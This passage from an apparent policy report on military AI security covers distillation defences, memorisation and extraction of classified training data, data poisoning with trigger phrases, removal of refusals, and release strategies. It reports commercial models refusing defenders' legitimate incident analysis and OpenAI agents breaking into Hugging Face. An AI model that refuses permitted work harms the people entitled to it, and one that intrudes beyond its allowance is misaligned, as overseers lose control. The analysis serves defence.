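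These purchasing bans wouldn't stop anyone from collecting Claude's answers. Chinese developers probably sell little to the US government, so American contractors would bear much of the burden because they would have to show where their models came from. Distillation leaves no certain trace in the finished model, so some contractors couldn't prove whether their models were distilled. Sanctions could do more damage, but a company that has already lost access to American chips has less to lose. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the April plan would worry Chinese laboratories much.

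### Defences, and what honest customers pay for them

Anthropic has tightened identity checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most, so students and small firms now face more checks. But a well-funded imitator can pay resellers to get round the checks. If a check added $10 to the cost of each fake account, 24,000 accounts would cost an extra $240,000, which is not much for a company training a leading model.

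A daily limit on each account does little to prevent copying when the questions are spread across many accounts. The developer has to find accounts that belong together, for instance through shared payment details, similar questions or activity at the same times. The three agencies also advise developers to look for new accounts that use their full allowance immediately, though a legitimate military unit that opened accounts at the start of an operation might show the same pattern.

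Developers commonly hide most of a model's reasoning because it is very good training material. DeepSeek tried to get around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The result may not match the model's actual reasoning, but it can still be useful for training. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a newer restriction on software that sends questions to Claude. On several recent models, new accounts can no longer change the earlier messages around a record of reasoning, and on the latest two the rule covers every account that connects through such software. Anthropic acknowledges that there are legitimate reasons to change these messages, and offers other ways to meet some of those needs.

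Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims that the new methods have cut the data that imitators collect by around 90 to 99%. A dataset that once took a month to gather would now take between ten months and more than eight years. But the company's statement in The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* refers to reasoning tokens, so imitators may still be collecting plenty of ordinary answers. They may also have moved to other developers' models. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that Anthropic made these measurements itself and that no independent auditor has checked them. Anthropic admits that it doesn't know how long the defences will last.

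The defences cost Anthropic and its customers money. The company says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, and Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that several developers had to change their software. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive. Anthropic puts the rate of false alarms below 0.1%. If that means up to one request in a thousand, and GenAI.mil's half a million near-daily users each asked ten questions a day, a similar filter could wrongly block up to 5,000 questions a day. A supplier could reasonably switch the filter off for users the military has vetted.

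The agencies also recommend that when a developer suspects an account of copying its model, it should give worse answers without telling the customer, since a warned imitator would switch accounts. Legitimate researchers should be told about any such change, but the developer first has to recognise them. Someone who compares thousands of answers to test a model for bias can look very like an imitator, and an independent researcher may have no institution to vouch for them. The Next Web objects that every false alarm leaves an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way of knowing it. This would be dangerous in military use, because a planning officer might act on one of those answers. On a military network, the supplier should block the request openly so that the officer knows to look elsewhere.

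On the classified network, the main risk of imitation comes from cleared users. A user who asked 200 questions a day could collect 5,000 answers, as many as the Shanghai team selected, in 25 days. At about 4 kilobytes each, the answers would total 20 megabytes, too little for an egress limit to catch, and they could include secrets that the model had repeated. The agency should therefore add up each user's questions over months and ask about unusual totals. It should also control removable drives, even for people who have no access to the weights.

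## Should a model be trained on classified data?

Until 2026, the language models on the Pentagon's classified networks could read secret documents to answer a question, but were not trained on them. The Pentagon now wants to train some models on classified material. That might make the models more useful to analysts, but they could then repeat secrets from their training, and a leak of their weights would do more damage.

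### The Pentagon's plan

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported, citing a US defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the training would take place in accredited data centres, where a copy of a company's model would be combined with the classified data. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The Pentagon would first test how well the models perform with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

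Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* reports that these models would be separate from the commercial versions, so the secrets should not reach the public product. But owning the data doesn't determine who owns the trained weights, and a company that kept a copy of the weights would also keep some of the secrets.

The department doesn't appear to have announced since then that classified training has begun. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers, which the outlet sued to obtain. The 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI envisage "iterative refinement" of models for work such as intelligence analysis, and let the companies receive military test datasets and mission briefings. A company can test a model on a dataset without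 training on it, so these terms don't amount to permission for classified training. The government blacked out its descriptions of later additions to the contracts, so it's unclear whether those additions permit it.

OpenAI's amended contract, dated 27 February 2026, also places company engineers inside military organisations, including combatant commands. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), defence intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use the company's services, so some of the most sensitive data seems to be outside the present deal.

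The department's change of suppliers has weakened the case for training. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models by September. Emil Michael, its technology chief, wants several suppliers because the leading model changes often. The department could use the same library of documents with any model, but it would have to repeat fine-tuning whenever it switched, and each round would produce another file containing secrets.

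### Measuring what a model has memorised

Researchers usually test for memorisation by giving a model the opening of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues word for word. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) required an exact match over the next 50 tokens. A model with 6 billion weights continued 33% of the sampled passages exactly when given 50 tokens of the opening, and 65% when given 450. The sample deliberately included many passages repeated in the training data. The researchers estimated that the model had memorised at least 1% of all its training data.

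In the same study, larger models memorised more, and models were more likely to output passages that were repeated in their training data. Both findings are worrying for an intelligence agency. Its reports often begin with standard headings, which an attacker can guess, and analysts copy important paragraphs from one report into the next.

A model can memorise some texts far more than others. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculated that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token passages from it at least half the time. For many less famous books, the share was tiny. An agency that tested a random sample of its reports could therefore find a low average and miss the few that the model has memorised almost word for word.

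A model's limited capacity is unlikely to stop it from memorizing classified documents. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025) trained models on random data, which contains no patterns to learn, and estimated that they could store about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights could hold about 3 gigabytes, while an archive of 100,000 reports at 5 kilobytes each would take up 0.5 gigabytes. The 3 gigabytes is an upper limit, because pre-training has already used much of the model's capacity.

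An attacker can sometimes extract training data without knowing how a passage begins. *Are LLMs Too Smart for Their Own Good?* (Ahmadi, Green and colleagues, 2024), a paper from a US defence contractor, recounts how researchers got ChatGPT to produce real names and email addresses from its training data by asking it to repeat the word "poem" over and over. It also describes an experiment in which fewer than 50 planted examples made a model memorise information that an attacker wanted to extract later. An insider who can add documents to the training set might therefore prepare a leak without access to the weights.

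An agency can use planted text for its own tests too. Before training, it invents some secrets, such as six-digit codes, and hides them among the real reports. Afterwards, it checks how highly the model ranks each planted code among all the possible ones. Researchers call this measure exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the planted code)

There are a million six-digit codes. If the planted one ranks first, its exposure is about 20 bits, and an attacker would find it on the first guess. If it ranks 500,000th, its exposure is 1 bit, and the model reveals almost nothing about it. The test needs few resources and no real secrets. But low exposure shows only that this method failed to find the code, and a thief with the weights could spend years trying others.

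### When harmless facts add up to a secret

A model can also reveal a secret that appears in none of its training documents, by inferring it from facts that do. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi et al., 2024) demonstrated this by fine-tuning a model on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a number. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it. In a military case, the unnamed place might be a secret base, and the distances might come from unclassified fuel records. This ability was unreliable in the paper's experiments, particularly when smaller models had to learn complicated patterns.

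Ahmadi and colleagues tried something similar with Meta's Llama 3 8B. They took 15 internal documents about a piece of software and treated as secret the fact that its developers had built it with a tool called Unreal Engine. Nine of the documents mentioned the tool. The team removed the mentions from four of these, which eliminated about 70% of all mentions, and turned the documents into 1,568 questions and answers for fine-tuning. When asked which software the developers had used, the fine-tuned model correctly named Unreal Engine.

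This experiment is weak evidence that the model inferred the answer. About 30% of the references were still in the training data, so the model may have recalled one of them. The experiment also included only one question, and Unreal Engine is popular enough to be a reasonable guess. The result is better evidence that removing most mentions of a secret from the training data may not stop a model from revealing it.

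Recall and inference require different remedies. If a model recites a secret paragraph, the agency can find that paragraph in the training data and remove it. If the model infers the secret, there is no such paragraph, and the agency would have to work out which combination of harmless facts revealed it. A thousand facts form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three, so no reviewer can check them all in advance.

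Inference also makes it hard to decide how secret the model itself is. An agency would normally give a collection of documents at least the classification of its most sensitive item. A model trained only on unclassified documents might still produce a secret answer, under the American rule that a combination of unclassified facts can be classified. Ahmadi and colleagues warn that an agency may have to keep raising a model's classification as it absorbs more data, until the people who needed it can no longer use it. (What the law says about classifying weights is a separate matter.)

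Documents that are safe to use for training this year's model might be unsafe for next year's, because a stronger model may find connections that a weaker one missed. An agency should therefore repeat its tests whenever it changes the base model, even if the training data stays the same. A thief could also upgrade a stolen model. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that a thief could supply the model with other stolen information and get answers above its original classification.

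### Cleaning the data and unlearning

The easiest remedy is to remove duplicates before training. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks*, found that a passage appearing ten times in the training data showed up in models' output about a thousand times as often as a passage appearing once. Software can easily find exact copies, but it has more trouble recognizing the same event when five analysts describe it in five different ways, and analysts write most about important secrets.

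An agency can also remove the most sensitive items, such as informants' names, from the training data. This is worth doing because a model can't recite a name it was never trained on. But the surrounding details may still identify the informant, and removing enough of them to prevent that could leave the document useless for training.

Unlearning is an attempt to remove information from a model after training. In a common version, engineers train the model to do worse on the text containing that information while keeping its performance on everything else. But the original training spreads the effect of each document across millions or even billions of weights, and Ahmadi and colleagues judged in 2024 that tracking and undoing those changes would be extremely difficult or impossible.

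Tests of unlearning can also be misleading. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined unlearning methods designed to keep the model useful. The treated models retained an average of 21% of what they were supposed to forget, and rounding their weights to 4 bits each raised this to 83%. Unlearning had changed the weights so slightly that rounding removed most of the changes. A thief might well round the weights anyway to make the file smaller, as someone had done with the leaked Miqu model, and could recover the secrets by accident.

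If a document should never have been in the training set, it is safer to delete the fine-tuned model and fine-tune a clean copy of the base model again, leaving that document out. Fine-tuning usually costs a small fraction of what pre-training does, so an agency can prepare for this by keeping the base model and a record of everything it added.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only one of these remedies that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any single record can affect the finished model. Let *M* be the training procedure, which includes some randomness. Let *D* and *D′* be two sets of training data that differ in one record, and let *S* be any set of possible results. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such *D*, *D′* and *S*:

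Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how far the two probabilities may differ. At ε = 0, they would be practically the same, so the model would reveal almost nothing about whether the record was in the training data, but it couldn't learn much from the data either. At ε = 2, a result can be at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely with the record as without it. Delta (δ) allows for rare cases that exceed this limit, so it should be tiny.

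Engineers usually achieve this by capping how much any one record can adjust the model's weights during training, then adding random noise to the combined adjustments. The noise hides the influence of a single record, but the model can still learn patterns that many records share.

Google's VaultGemma (2025) shows how much capability a model can lose when it is trained with differential privacy. It is an open-weight model with a billion weights, which Google trained from scratch with ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, about one in nine billion. When Google prompted it with 50-token openings from its training data, it found no detectable memorisation. But VaultGemma answered only about 11% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, against roughly 40% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size. On PIQA, which tests common sense about physical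 objects, the gap was smaller, 68% against 74%. Google described VaultGemma as about as useful overall as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

Gemma 3 differs from VaultGemma in other ways, so privacy may not explain the whole gap. An agency could also reduce the performance loss by starting with an ordinary model, which would keep its general abilities, and using differential privacy only for the fine-tuning. However, noise does more damage when the dataset is small, and it would affect rare facts most, which may be what an analyst wants from secret reports.

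The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or about two pages of text. If a secret appears in five sequences, the effective ε rises from 2 to 10. The secret could then make an output up to about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely, which is a very weak limit. Google says that VaultGemma can generally provide information that appears in many of its training sequences. An agency could count everything about one informant as a single record, but it would have to find all of it first and then add more noise in training. Even then, differential privacy would not stop a model from inferring a secret from many separate facts.

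### Keeping secrets outside the weights

With retrieval, the secrets stay in a library and the model sees only a few passages at a time. A system with document-level permissions works as follows:

1. The user logs in, and the software looks up their clearance and current projects.
2. When the user asks a question, the software searches only the documents that this person may see.
3. It passes the best matches to the model along with the question.
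4. The model writes an answer, which the software labels at least as highly as the most sensitive passage it used.
5. When the session ends, the software clears the passages from the model's working memory.

The permission check has to come before the model receives anything. Ahmadi and colleagues tested more than 100 models and found that all of them sometimes failed to follow instructions, so giving a model a forbidden passage and telling it not to reveal its contents is poor protection.

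Their paper also describes how to keep projects apart. In its example, five operators each work on a different type of helicopter and may see only that type's data. At the start of each session, the system creates a fresh copy of the software with access to one library, and it destroys that copy when the operator leaves. This works only if nobody has trained the shared model on data from the five projects.

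An agency that insists on training could instead fine-tune a separate model for each compartment, a group of secrets with its own list of approved readers. To save storage, it can keep one base model and a small file of extra weights for each compartment. But an analyst who needs three compartments must either switch between three models or use one trained on all three, which brings back the risk of inference. Ten compartments can form 1,023 combinations, which a retrieval system can handle by changing a list of permissions. Separate models make sense for a few stable groups.

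Permissions protect documents only if the documents are labelled correctly. If 1% of a library's 50,000 documents were labelled too low, 500 would be open to the wrong people. In October 2026 the Pentagon started a pilot programme that uses AI to manage classification (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). According to the memo behind the programme, outdated procedures have caused "dysfunction". Better labels would make retrieval safer, but a model that systematically mislabels one kind of document could open thousands to the wrong people at once, so people should check samples of its work.

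Commercial suppliers have reason to favour retrieval. Nicolas Chaillan, whose company Ask Sage sells an AI platform to the military, told Fortune (2026) that the market for helping government use AI securely is worth about $2 billion. In The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?*, Brian Raymond, head of the company Unstructured, says retrieval lets analysts see only what their job requires. In the same article, Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies calls the problem a Catch-22 because too much data creates a security risk and too little makes the tool less effective. Retrieval only eases this conflict, since strict permissions can hide a document that an analyst needs.

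### One assistant, built twice

Suppose an agency wants an assistant for analysts who study a foreign country's air defences. It has 100,000 secret reports of about 5 kilobytes each, or 500 megabytes, and an open-weight model with 7 billion weights. The agency builds the assistant twice, first by fine-tuning the model on the reports, then by using the original model with the reports in a retrieval library.

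| | Fine-tuned on the reports | Original model with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Thief takes only the weights | Gets memorised passages and the analytical skills learned from the reports | Gets a model that anyone can download |
| Thief takes the document store | Gets every report, if the agency still keeps the archive online | Gets every report |
| Agency withdraws a report | Must train again to be sure | Deletes it from the library |
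| New report arrives | Has no effect until the next training | Is available as soon as the library adds it |
| Analyst asks about a pattern across the archive | May get a useful answer without sources | Gets an answer from a few passages, with sources |

If the fine-tuned model has memorised 1% of the reports, its weights contain about 5 megabytes of secret text, or about 1,700 pages. A thief has to extract this text without knowing which pages the model memorised, but the agency has to assume that any report may have leaked. If the agency uses retrieval instead, the stolen weights contain none of the reports.

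The library then becomes the better target. It is 500 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the weight file, so a thief who could send out a gigabyte a day would need only 12 hours to take it. The agency should therefore encrypt the library separately, store it away from the weights and raise an alarm when any account reads an unusual number of documents. The search index needs the same protection because it stores passages as lists of numbers, and *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can often turn such lists back into the original words.

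The analyst would lose some abilities with retrieval. Suppose they ask which radar units usually move before an exercise, and the evidence is scattered across 3,000 reports. Ahmadi and colleagues got the best results from passages of 300 to 1,000 tokens. If the assistant retrieved ten passages of 500 tokens, it would have only 5,000 tokens of text and miss nearly all the evidence. The fine-tuned model might have learned the pattern, but it couldn't show where its answer came from, and the analyst would have trouble telling whether the answer was made up. An ordinary database of unit movements might work better than either assistant. Retrieval also struggles when a report uses an abbreviation that the question doesn't.

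The agency can recover some of what it loses by leaving classified data out of training if it fine-tunes the model on invented reports that use the real format and vocabulary, and keeps the real reports in the library. Someone who stole the model would learn how the agency writes, which has some value, but not the facts in the real reports. Defense One (2026) describes start-ups that offer secure fine-tuning of open models for classified and front-line use, and a buyer should ask them whether invented data would be enough.

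Training a model on real secrets is hard to justify except for a narrow task that retrieval has been shown unable to do, and for a small group of users who are all allowed to see everything in the training data. The Pentagon's planned trial on unclassified data could identify such tasks if it compares the trained model with a retrieval system on the same questions. The trial should also include planted secrets, because measuring performance alone wouldn't show what the model might later give away.

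## How widely should models with military uses be released?

A model that contains no secrets can still help an enemy, because it will write code, summarise intelligence or look for software flaws for whoever runs it. Its developer therefore has to decide who may use it and who, if anyone, may have the weights. A developer that starts with tight restrictions can relax them later, but it can't take back weights it has published. This is a reason to be cautious at first, though caution also has drawbacks for defenders.

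### The options and what they leave to leak

The widest release is open weights, followed by an interface open to anyone with an account. Trusted access limits the model, or its riskier functions, to vetted users. The narrowest option is a version only for government.

| Release | Who can use the model | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone, on their own machines | Only what users add, such as fine-tuning, documents and questions |
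| Public interface | Anyone with an account | The weights, customers' conversations, and the model's abilities through distillation |
| Trusted access | Vetted people and organisations | The same things, plus the functions withheld from the public, but through fewer accounts |
| Government-only version | Officials and cleared contractors | The weights, any secrets in them, and the users' questions |

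If a government-only version shares its base with a public product, the restriction protects only what the government has added.

### Why armed forces want open weights

An agency that has downloaded an open-weight model can run it offline, hide its questions from the supplier and keep using the model if the supplier goes bankrupt or falls out with the government. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, for example, forced it to move its classified work to other companies' models. A closed supplier can also install its weights on a classified network, but it then has to trust the site to guard them. If an enemy captures a field laptop running a model built on open weights, the base model doesn't leak, because its weights are already public.

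In *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (2026), Cory Ondrejka argues that policymakers should treat American open models as a defence asset, because disconnected networks cannot reach commercial services. He discloses that he is chief technology officer of Onebrief, which sells planning software to military commands.

Open weights also let an agency inspect a model and test it for as long as it likes without showing the developer what it is testing for. But nobody can work out everything a model will do by reading its billions of weights, and tests can miss a behaviour that appears only after a particular phrase. Developers that publish weights often withhold the training data, so the agency may not be able to check that either.

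Scale AI built its military model, Defense Llama, from an open model, Meta's Llama 3. According to Scale's *Defense Llama* (2024), the company fine-tuned Llama 3 on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and defence policy, and offers the result only in controlled government environments. Scale wanted to remove refusals because ordinary models declined questions about planning a war even on classified networks, where every user had approval. In DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024), Scale's Dan Tadross said that an officer who gets the reply "You should seek a diplomatic solution" during an exercise will slam the laptop shut.

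In a demonstration for DefenseScoop, Tadross asked which munition would destroy a hardened structure with the least damage to a nearby civilian building. Defense Llama listed factors to weigh, such as distance and the target's hardness, while an unnamed commercial model declined to answer. Scale ran the demonstration, which showed that Defense Llama would answer but did not establish whether its answers were right.

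Scale could remove the refusals from Llama itself, as can anyone else who downloads the weights, whereas with a closed model it would have needed the developer's help. A thief who took Defense Llama would gain fairly little, because they could instead download Llama 3 for free and train it on published doctrine. The thief would gain more if Scale trained Defense Llama on more sensitive material than the announcement describes.

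Meta (2025) has since claimed that dozens of organisations use Llama for American military and intelligence work, and that Amazon Web Services and Snowflake are extending it to highly sensitive networks.

### The responders who could not use American models

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The team first sent the material to leading commercial models. The requests contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the models' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. One of the models was Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*.

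The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own servers. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials in it left the company's systems. People defending a military network would value that privacy at least as much as the speed.

Hugging Face's disclosure says that its existing monitoring software, which also uses a language model, alerted it to the attack, and that it used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct what the intruder had done. Headlines that credit the Chinese model with stopping the attack go further than this, although the company's head of machine learning did tell CNBC that GLM-5.2 helped to contain the attack quickly.

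Hugging Face concluded that defenders should have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident, and said this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Its co-founder Clément Delangue went further, writing on X that all defenders need "more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones", according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. Hugging Face's business depends on sharing open models, which gives it a reason to favor the broader claim, so the narrower one deserves more weight. The narrower claim is also better supported, because one incident can show that safeguards sometimes block defenders but not how many attackers they stop.

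An American military team might not be allowed to copy this solution, because purchasing bans now before Congress would keep Chinese models off federal systems. There are security reasons for such a ban. If the bans pass, the Pentagon would need either a capable American open-weight model or a closed model whose supplier has switched off the relevant refusals in advance.

### ChatBIT and the limits of a licence

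Chinese military researchers used Meta's Llama even though its licence forbade military use, with an exception from November 2024 for American agencies and their contractors. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, describe a paper by six researchers, some at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 military dialogue records to make ChatBIT, a tool for analysing intelligence and answering military questions. Meta called the use "unauthorized" but had little means to prevent it. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, likewise calls enforcement a challenge once the weights are public.

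It is less clear how good ChatBIT was. A widely repeated figure of 90% of GPT-4's performance refers to Vicuna-13B, the model ChatBIT's makers compared it with. According to *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), ChatBIT beat Vicuna on BLEU and ROUGE. These scores mostly count how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, which is a poor test of military judgement. ChatBIT's makers did not say whether anyone had put it into service.

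Fine-tuning a model takes far less data than pre-training it. The Shanghai team that copied OpenAI's o1 used only 10,750 examples. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison is misleading because those tokens are for pre-training, which Meta had already paid for.

ChatBIT may not be a case of open release. Both accounts identify its base model as Llama 2 but date that model to February 2023, when Meta released the first LLaMA with restricted access. Its weights soon leaked. If ChatBIT was built on the first LLaMA, the Chinese team may have used leaked weights, and the case would be better evidence about trusted access than about openness.

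Other Chinese defence organisations adapted Llama. Cheung reports that researchers at the aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, while a second program made rapid adjustments. In a simulation, the combination raised the score for successful jamming by about 25 to 31%. This is better evidence of military usefulness than ChatBIT's word counts, though a real enemy would be much less predictable than the simulator.

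These cases were a stronger argument in 2024 than they are now for keeping American weights closed. Chinese companies have since released some of the best open-weight models, so the Chinese army can fine-tune a domestic model instead. Withholding an American model's weights would still deny something to China, smaller states and armed groups if the model were better than anything already available.

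### Should military models be separate?

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) objects to building military systems on commercial models, whether open or closed. It argues that the debate about AI and weapons has focused on chemical, biological and nuclear threats and neglected surveillance and target selection, where armies already use AI.

Their argument starts with the personal information in the text that developers scrape from the web or buy from data brokers to train commercial models. The same information can help an army track people, so the model connects advertising data to target lists. They say that keeping the weights secret doesn't solve this, because outsiders can use the model's answers to extract training data or imitate the model. No method reliably removes personal data after training.

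They add that commercial models bring new weaknesses into military systems. Armed forces normally require traceability, a record of where each part of a system came from. Nobody can supply that for a model trained on much of the web and then adjusted using ratings from unknown workers. Someone could plant web pages that train the model to misbehave when a prompt contains a certain phrase, and every military version built on that model might inherit the fault.

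The paper's argument about personal data is less convincing. Its main examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, Israeli systems used in Gaza, which it acknowledges are not commercial models of this kind. A model has usually memorised little about an ordinary person and may invent the rest, so an army that wanted to find someone would do better to buy a data broker's records. A closer example is a project that combined a face-recognition service with a language model to infer strangers' names and jobs. But the face-recognition service supplied the personal data when someone used the tool, so removing such data from the model's training set would not have prevented this, though restrictions on brokers and face-search companies might have.

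Khlaaf and colleagues also go too far when they call discussion of publishing weights futile. Distillation yields only an approximation of the model and extraction yields only fragments, whereas someone with the weights has the whole model.

The argument about traceability is harder to answer, because encryption, access rules and retrieval protect a model from outsiders but do nothing about a fault that was already in the weights when they arrived. However, a military-only model would avoid this problem only if its builders could trace their own data. One person reading 100,000 tokens a day, roughly the length of a novel, would need 100 million working days to check 10 trillion tokens. A state that wanted a general model would therefore probably train it on much the same web text, with much the same risk. Khlaaf and colleagues concede that separate models would not fix inaccuracy or prevent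 the extraction of training data, and they recommend only assessing whether such models are feasible.

Money is another objection. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025), a study of state-backed models written with Ukraine in mind, reports that Brazil set aside $200 million for a national language model and Bulgaria invested $100 million in one called BgGPT. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, which is at least a thousand times what Brazil set aside.

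A model built on a small budget can still do well in a specialty. BgGPT got some of the best results on Bulgarian school exams, particularly among models of its size. A military model might likewise do well on its service's jargon while lagging in programming and general reasoning. Staff would notice, and some would go back to public chatbots. Tadross, whose company sells the technology, considers failing to adopt it a greater risk than adopting it in a measured way.

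A cheaper option is to use a commercial base model but keep military data separate. The armed forces bring new weights into the military network, let no military data out, and have a team test each new base model for planted behaviour before anyone relies on it. Those tests will miss some faults. For a narrow task such as sorting radar signals, where the armed forces collected the data themselves, they can afford to build a separate model and trace what went into it.

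### How long a stolen ability stays valuable

Stealing a general model gives the thief an advantage only until an equally good one is free to download. Researchers have made several estimates of how long that takes.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares models on an index that combines many tests. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 4 months since January. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put the lag in cyber abilities at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the lag at 6 to 7 months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the strongest open model.

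The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Average scores can also hide a larger gap on the hardest tasks. In a joint British and American evaluation, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but fell well short of leading American models at exploiting 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block any of this work.

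The lag makes egress limits more useful. At a limit of 1 gigabyte a day, stealing a compressed trillion-weight model takes 125 days. If the theft begins on the day the model comes out, the thief has little time left to use it.

| Lag of open-weight models | Exclusive use after a 125-day theft |
|---|---|
| 4 months (general ability) | None |
| 7 months (top of the cyber estimates) | About 3 months |
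| 14 months (the cyber estimate doubled) | About 10 months |

A thief who got into the developer's systems before the release would have a longer lead. Even three months may be enough for a state that wants to break into particular networks, though such a lead is worth almost nothing for drafting memos. If distillation gets harder or Chinese companies stop publishing their best weights, the lag could grow, and stolen models would then keep their value for longer.

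A developer can use the same estimates to decide when to publish weights. Once open models of equal ability exist, publishing another adds little danger. Before then, each month of delay gives defenders time to fix the flaws the new model can find.

None of this applies to secrets or military tuning, because no public release will ever contain them. If a model has memorised an informant's name, leaking it is dangerous for as long as the informant or their family could come to harm. A convoy's route may be worthless in a week. Tuning that reveals how a headquarters plans stays useful to an adversary until the headquarters changes its methods, which can take years.

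Adversaries can also use a copy of a model to develop attacks on the original for as long as the military uses it. With an open-weight base model, every adversary can do this from the first day. An army that builds on one should therefore expect enemies to have studied it, and should check the model's answers against other evidence before acting on them.

### Trusted access in practice

Trusted access is meant to give defenders a powerful model before attackers have an open-weight equivalent. The clearest sign that Anthropic's Project Glasswing has helped is the 271 Firefox flaws that Mozilla credited to Claude Mythos Preview, which Mozilla could fix before attackers had a comparable tool. With a lag of 6 to 7 months from the model's announcement in April 2026, an open-weight equivalent would arrive in October or November. Despite Glasswing's vetting, outsiders reached the model through a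 contractor's access.

OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme only after the attack, too late to help when the company needed it. OpenAI announced this on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. The intruder had moved through several of Hugging Face's internal clusters in a weekend, so even a three-day check would have been too slow. OpenAI said in its September announcement of GPT-6 Astra that it would widen access and loosen cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. It is too early to say whether Daybreak reaches defenders any faster.

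Ondrejka wants federal agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and cleared contractors to have verified access to full-strength tools. Every action would be logged, and organisations could enrol quickly during a major incident. He acknowledges that an intruder could steal a defender's login. His most useful suggestion is to measure how long authorised defenders wait for the best tool and how often models refuse approved work. Without those figures, a supplier could know how many organisations it has admitted but not whether they could use the model during an attack.

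An attacker could exploit emergency enrolment by posing as a victim who urgently needs access. It would be safer to vet organisations beforehand and leave the riskier functions switched off until a named person requests them.

On a military network, the supplier can give those functions only to users whose jobs require them. A cyber defence team needs a model that will read malicious code, but a logistics clerk doesn't. If 5,000 of GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users had the full tool, a password stolen at random would have about a 0.3% chance of opening it. An attacker would try to find out who the 5,000 were, so those accounts would need the strictest login checks and the closest monitoring.

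## What can export controls, secrecy law and criminal law do?

A government can use laws to forbid a developer from releasing a model, decide which foreigners may use it, or imprison someone who steals it. These laws work best on people within the government's jurisdiction, such as suppliers, employees and customers. A foreign intelligence service will not comply with export controls, but the threat of penalties can make the companies it targets guard their models more carefully.

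### How export law applies to a model

The US Commerce Department controls exports of civilian technology that could have military uses. A company that wants to send something abroad works through these steps:

1. It checks whether the item is on Commerce's control list, where each entry has a classification number and often a performance threshold.
2. It checks the destination. The same item may need a licence for China but not for Britain.
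3. It checks who will use the item and for what. Some users, including Chinese and Russian military intelligence, require a licence even for items that are not on the list.
4. If it needs a licence, it applies to Commerce, which can approve, refuse or attach conditions.

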